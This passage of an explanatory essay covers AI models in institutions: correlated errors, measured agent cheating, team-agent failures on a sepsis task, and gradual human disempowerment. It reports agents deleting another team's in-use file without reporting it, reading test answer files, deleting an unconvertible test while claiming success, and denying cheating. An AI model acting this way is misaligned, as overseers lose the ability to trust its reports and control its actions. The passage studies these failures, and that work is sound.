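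Published text can have a similar effect on training. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and developers trained later models on text that included these accounts. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make some other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but nobody had intended to teach the models this behavior.

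### One model in many institutions

Suppose a hospital's software misses 5 percent of serious cases, and each patient it sends home visits a second hospital. If the second hospital's software also misses 5 percent but makes independent mistakes, the two together will miss only 0.25 percent of serious cases. If both hospitals use the same model and give it the same information, they will still miss 5 percent, because the second will repeat the first's mistakes.

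Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. On a four-choice test, models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

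Human institutions also share errors. For years NATO's planners believed the Soviet Union had 175 full-strength divisions, and business schools have taught generations of managers the same methods. Errors are easier to correct when hospitals share a model, because its developer can fix a fault for all of them at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, which is harder when no hospital has different results to compare.

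### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It achieved the measurable part of the request, freeing the space, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

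The table includes figures from Faisal and from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

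Small differences in this table could be chance, since the 95 percent range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone probably runs from about 1 to 8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for that. Two of Google's models are nearly 55 points apart, so cheating is not inevitable in learning systems, or even in one company's models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

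Cheating can also make a system look much more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some found published solutions on the internet, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, although warnings made the problem worse for four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the computers that ran the test.

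### Responsibility in a team of agents

A team of agents can behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model, on the same tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

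The agents were asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The two goals could not both be met, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case would be fatal.

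With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from the model's capability or its results on a different task.

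Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders finished their own parts but were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on patient data, and they more often left problems alone when they found them. Averaged over the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fits the news task less well.

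Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anybody's code, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A human organization could use the same remedy for suboptimization. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. They also treated the single agent's balance between cost and lives as the right one, which seems reasonable for sepsis but would be easier to dispute for a less deadly disease.

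### What learning systems may do better

Earlier methods discarded most of what people knew. McNamara erased Lansdale's "x-factor", and planners never saw anything an adviser in Vietnam had noticed about a hamlet beyond the answers to fixed questions. A language model can search thousands of written reports and count, for instance, how many describe officials stealing rice, even if nobody thought to put that question on a form.

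In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her team examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A count of completed tasks would have recorded this as a success. The deception was visible only in the text of the session, and no manager could have read all 8,600.

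Free text can also improve decisions about people. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 17 percent more people still in the job a month later. This is encouraging, since interviews have often made human predictions worse. But applicants may learn to tailor their answers to the software, and Goodhart's law will then apply to those answers as it does to numerical measures.

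A learning system also has no career to protect, unlike Dickins or the officers who inflated body counts. It can give a junior analyst and a general the same answer.

A learning system won't necessarily be candid about its results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Training may reward a model for appearing successful, much as the Army rewarded officers for high body counts. But a developer can change the training and run the same test again, which is easier than changing what an army rewards. The people in charge of the system still have careers to protect, and they can keep asking it for new answers until they get one they like.

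The strongest advantage may be that investigators can rerun a learning system and change one thing at a time. Such experiments can separate causes that historians of Vietnam or the Bronx can only argue about. New York could not close the same fire companies twice, once with better dispatching and once without, and Bloom's trial in India took years and covered 17 firms. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times each, and could add a safety lead while leaving everything else the same. Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, from "accepted" to "rejected", to see what difference it made.

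They can also audit what the system did. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to read another model's full reasoning and actions and mark where that model cheated. The institute checked this monitor against known examples and treats its results as a lower limit on cheating, since it may miss some cases. Köbis and colleagues suggest that giving orders to machines may leave more evidence than giving them to people, which could discourage some managers from asking for anything dishonest.

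An audit is still possible only if someone kept the records. Dell and Querubin could recalculate the hamlet scores only because a lawsuit had preserved the advisers' answers. Rerunning the software also reproduces only its decision, not the effects of acting on it. An army could repeatedly rerun a system that chooses which village to bomb, but it would have to carry out the bombing to learn its effects.

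### Do institutions stay responsive because they need people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. A government that needs taxpayers and skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. It also has to avoid antagonizing its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials can use their judgment when a rule would do obvious harm.

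On this argument, institutions will face less pressure to treat these people well if AI systems replace them. No system has to rebel for this to happen. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to faster competitors, and governments may fear falling behind other countries. The changes also reinforce one another, because firms that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

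The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, a country whose government gets its income mainly from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments depend less on their citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused dishonest instructions more often than the models did, which supports another step in the argument.

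*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans slowly lose power. A financial crash, a war or a public revolt could interrupt the process at any stage. That possibility is a good reason to doubt a forecast of permanent disempowerment, but institutions could become much less responsive well before any such interruption.

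History also gives reasons to doubt how much human participation protects people. Thousands of people took part in the body count, and most of the airmen who bombed cities obeyed their orders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by people have done terrible things, but they claim that the need for human cooperation has limited the damage somewhat. They acknowledge that this effect is hard to recognize because nobody has seen a society without that need. The lack of a comparison also makes their claim hard to test.

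Governments also have reasons to stay responsive other than dependence on their people. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working but still vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it already had an elected parliament, independent courts and a professional civil service when it found oil in 1969. Its history is therefore better evidence that a country can keep such institutions than that it could build them once its government no longer needed its people.
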